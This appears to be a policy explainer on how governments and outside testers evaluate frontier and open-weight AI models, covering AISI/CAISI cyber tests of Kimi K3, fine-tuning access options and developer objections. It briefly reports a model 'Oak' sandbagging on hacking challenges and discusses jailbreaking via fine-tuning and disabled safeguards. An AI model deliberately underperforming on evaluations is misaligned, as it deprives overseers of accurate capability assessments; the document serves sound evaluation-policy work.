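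Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers, evaluate models itself or through independent experts, and impose fines. For an evaluation, it can request access through an API (an interface that lets outside software use the model) or by other technical means. An API that only accepts prompts wouldn't allow fine-tuning. The Act's wording could also cover a fine-tuning service, but it isn't yet clear whether the Commission will ask for one.

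### Tests on named models

In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It covered only cyberattack skills, and the published account mentions no training of the model's weights. The institutes released it four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing those weights. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

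One test gave Kimi K3 41 tasks that required exploiting known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the leading models did so on 20 of the tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

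Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could range from under 1% to about 45%. The single success proves that the model can carry out the attack, but the average score doesn't show how well it could do after further training.

The institutes tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off to reduce refusals and measure "maximal capabilities". Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably don't explain much of the gap between the models. Leaving out SFT may have mattered little here, since OpenAI found that SFT didn't improve gpt-oss on hacking puzzles. It would matter more for an exam on dangerous facts.

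CAISI has also tested open models on science. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, covered scientific knowledge, cyber skills, software engineering and mathematics. CAISI found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. For its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used FrontierScience, a set of olympiad and PhD-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology, among other tests. It used the combined results to estimate how far the model lagged behind others. These comparisons don't require an upper bound on what each model knows, but CAISI didn't need Moonshot's or DeepSeek's permission to look for one, because both models' weights are public.

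In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering the pretraining data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but would not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. The study tested a safeguard rather than what the models already knew, so a model that regained an ability might have learned it during fine-tuning.

In some areas, models already score so high that a higher score from fine-tuning would not change the conclusion much. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. It also estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap persists, within a year anyone will be able to fine-tune a model as capable as today's closed models. Governments therefore have the most to gain from fine-tuning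 open models that still score low on dangerous subjects.

### What outside testers need

For closed models, testers depend on the developer's cooperation. When the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, set out its approach to evaluations, it relied on leading companies' agreement to work with governments on testing. It couldn't test every model, so it chose those it considered most likely to be dangerous. An agreement to cooperate on testing doesn't necessarily entitle the institute to train the model.

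The table compares the main kinds of access a developer could offer.

| Access | How testers could fine-tune | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | They couldn't | A low score may hide knowledge |
| The public fine-tuning service | By uploading questions and answers | Filters may reject dangerous questions, and the settings may be too limited |
| A private service without filters | By uploading questions and answers | The developer may see the answers |
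| Training by the developer | The developer would do it for them | Testers have to trust that it trained the model properly |
| The weights | On their own computers | Someone could steal or leak the model |

A helpful-only version would help with written answers, though it matters less on an exam like WMDP, where models rarely refuse. Switching off system-level safeguards, as in the tests of American models, may remove only the filters around a model and leave its refusal training in place.

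Keeping test answers secret is harder with fine-tuning than with prompting. A tester who only prompts a model sends the developer questions, but one who fine-tunes it through the developer's service also sends the correct answers. If the tester rotates questions between training and testing so that every question counts towards the score, the developer eventually receives the whole answer key. A fixed split exposes only the training answers, but leaves fewer questions for the test. Government testers may also base questions on sensitive information about real threats, which they can't share with a company.

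Testers also have limited time. In the second phase of the contest, the investigators had 80 person-hours for five models, or 16 for each, which wasn't enough to train Oak on the hacking challenges where it was sandbagging. A multiple-choice exam takes less work per run, but trying six learning rates on four splits still takes 24 runs. Testers can prepare the questions and software in advance if the developer tells them early enough what access they will have.

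### Why developers withhold access

Developers worry that outsiders with deep access could leak trade secrets, and supporting those outsiders takes staff time. Advocates of wider access think leaks are unlikely and propose technical controls that let testers run experiments without copying the model. They also suggest practices from other industries, such as dividing sensitive duties among several people and appointing one person to liaise with testers.

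Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, quotes a warning in NIST's earlier draft guidance that offering fine-tuning through an API "can significantly limit options to prevent jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). This is a good reason to be careful about selling fine-tuning to the public, but a weaker reason to refuse it to a few vetted testers, who could use a separate copy of the model that the developer deletes afterwards.

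If a developer still refuses, it could train the model itself on questions the testers supply, then let them ask the held-out questions. The testers could check that the training took place by including 20 questions about invented compounds. An untrained model would guess about five answers correctly and have less than one chance in a thousand of getting 12 or more right. A lower score wouldn't prove that the developer had skipped the training, because models often reach their best fine-tuned score before they learn unfamiliar facts. The testers would also need to see the training records, since even a high score wouldn't show whether the developer had chosen good settings.
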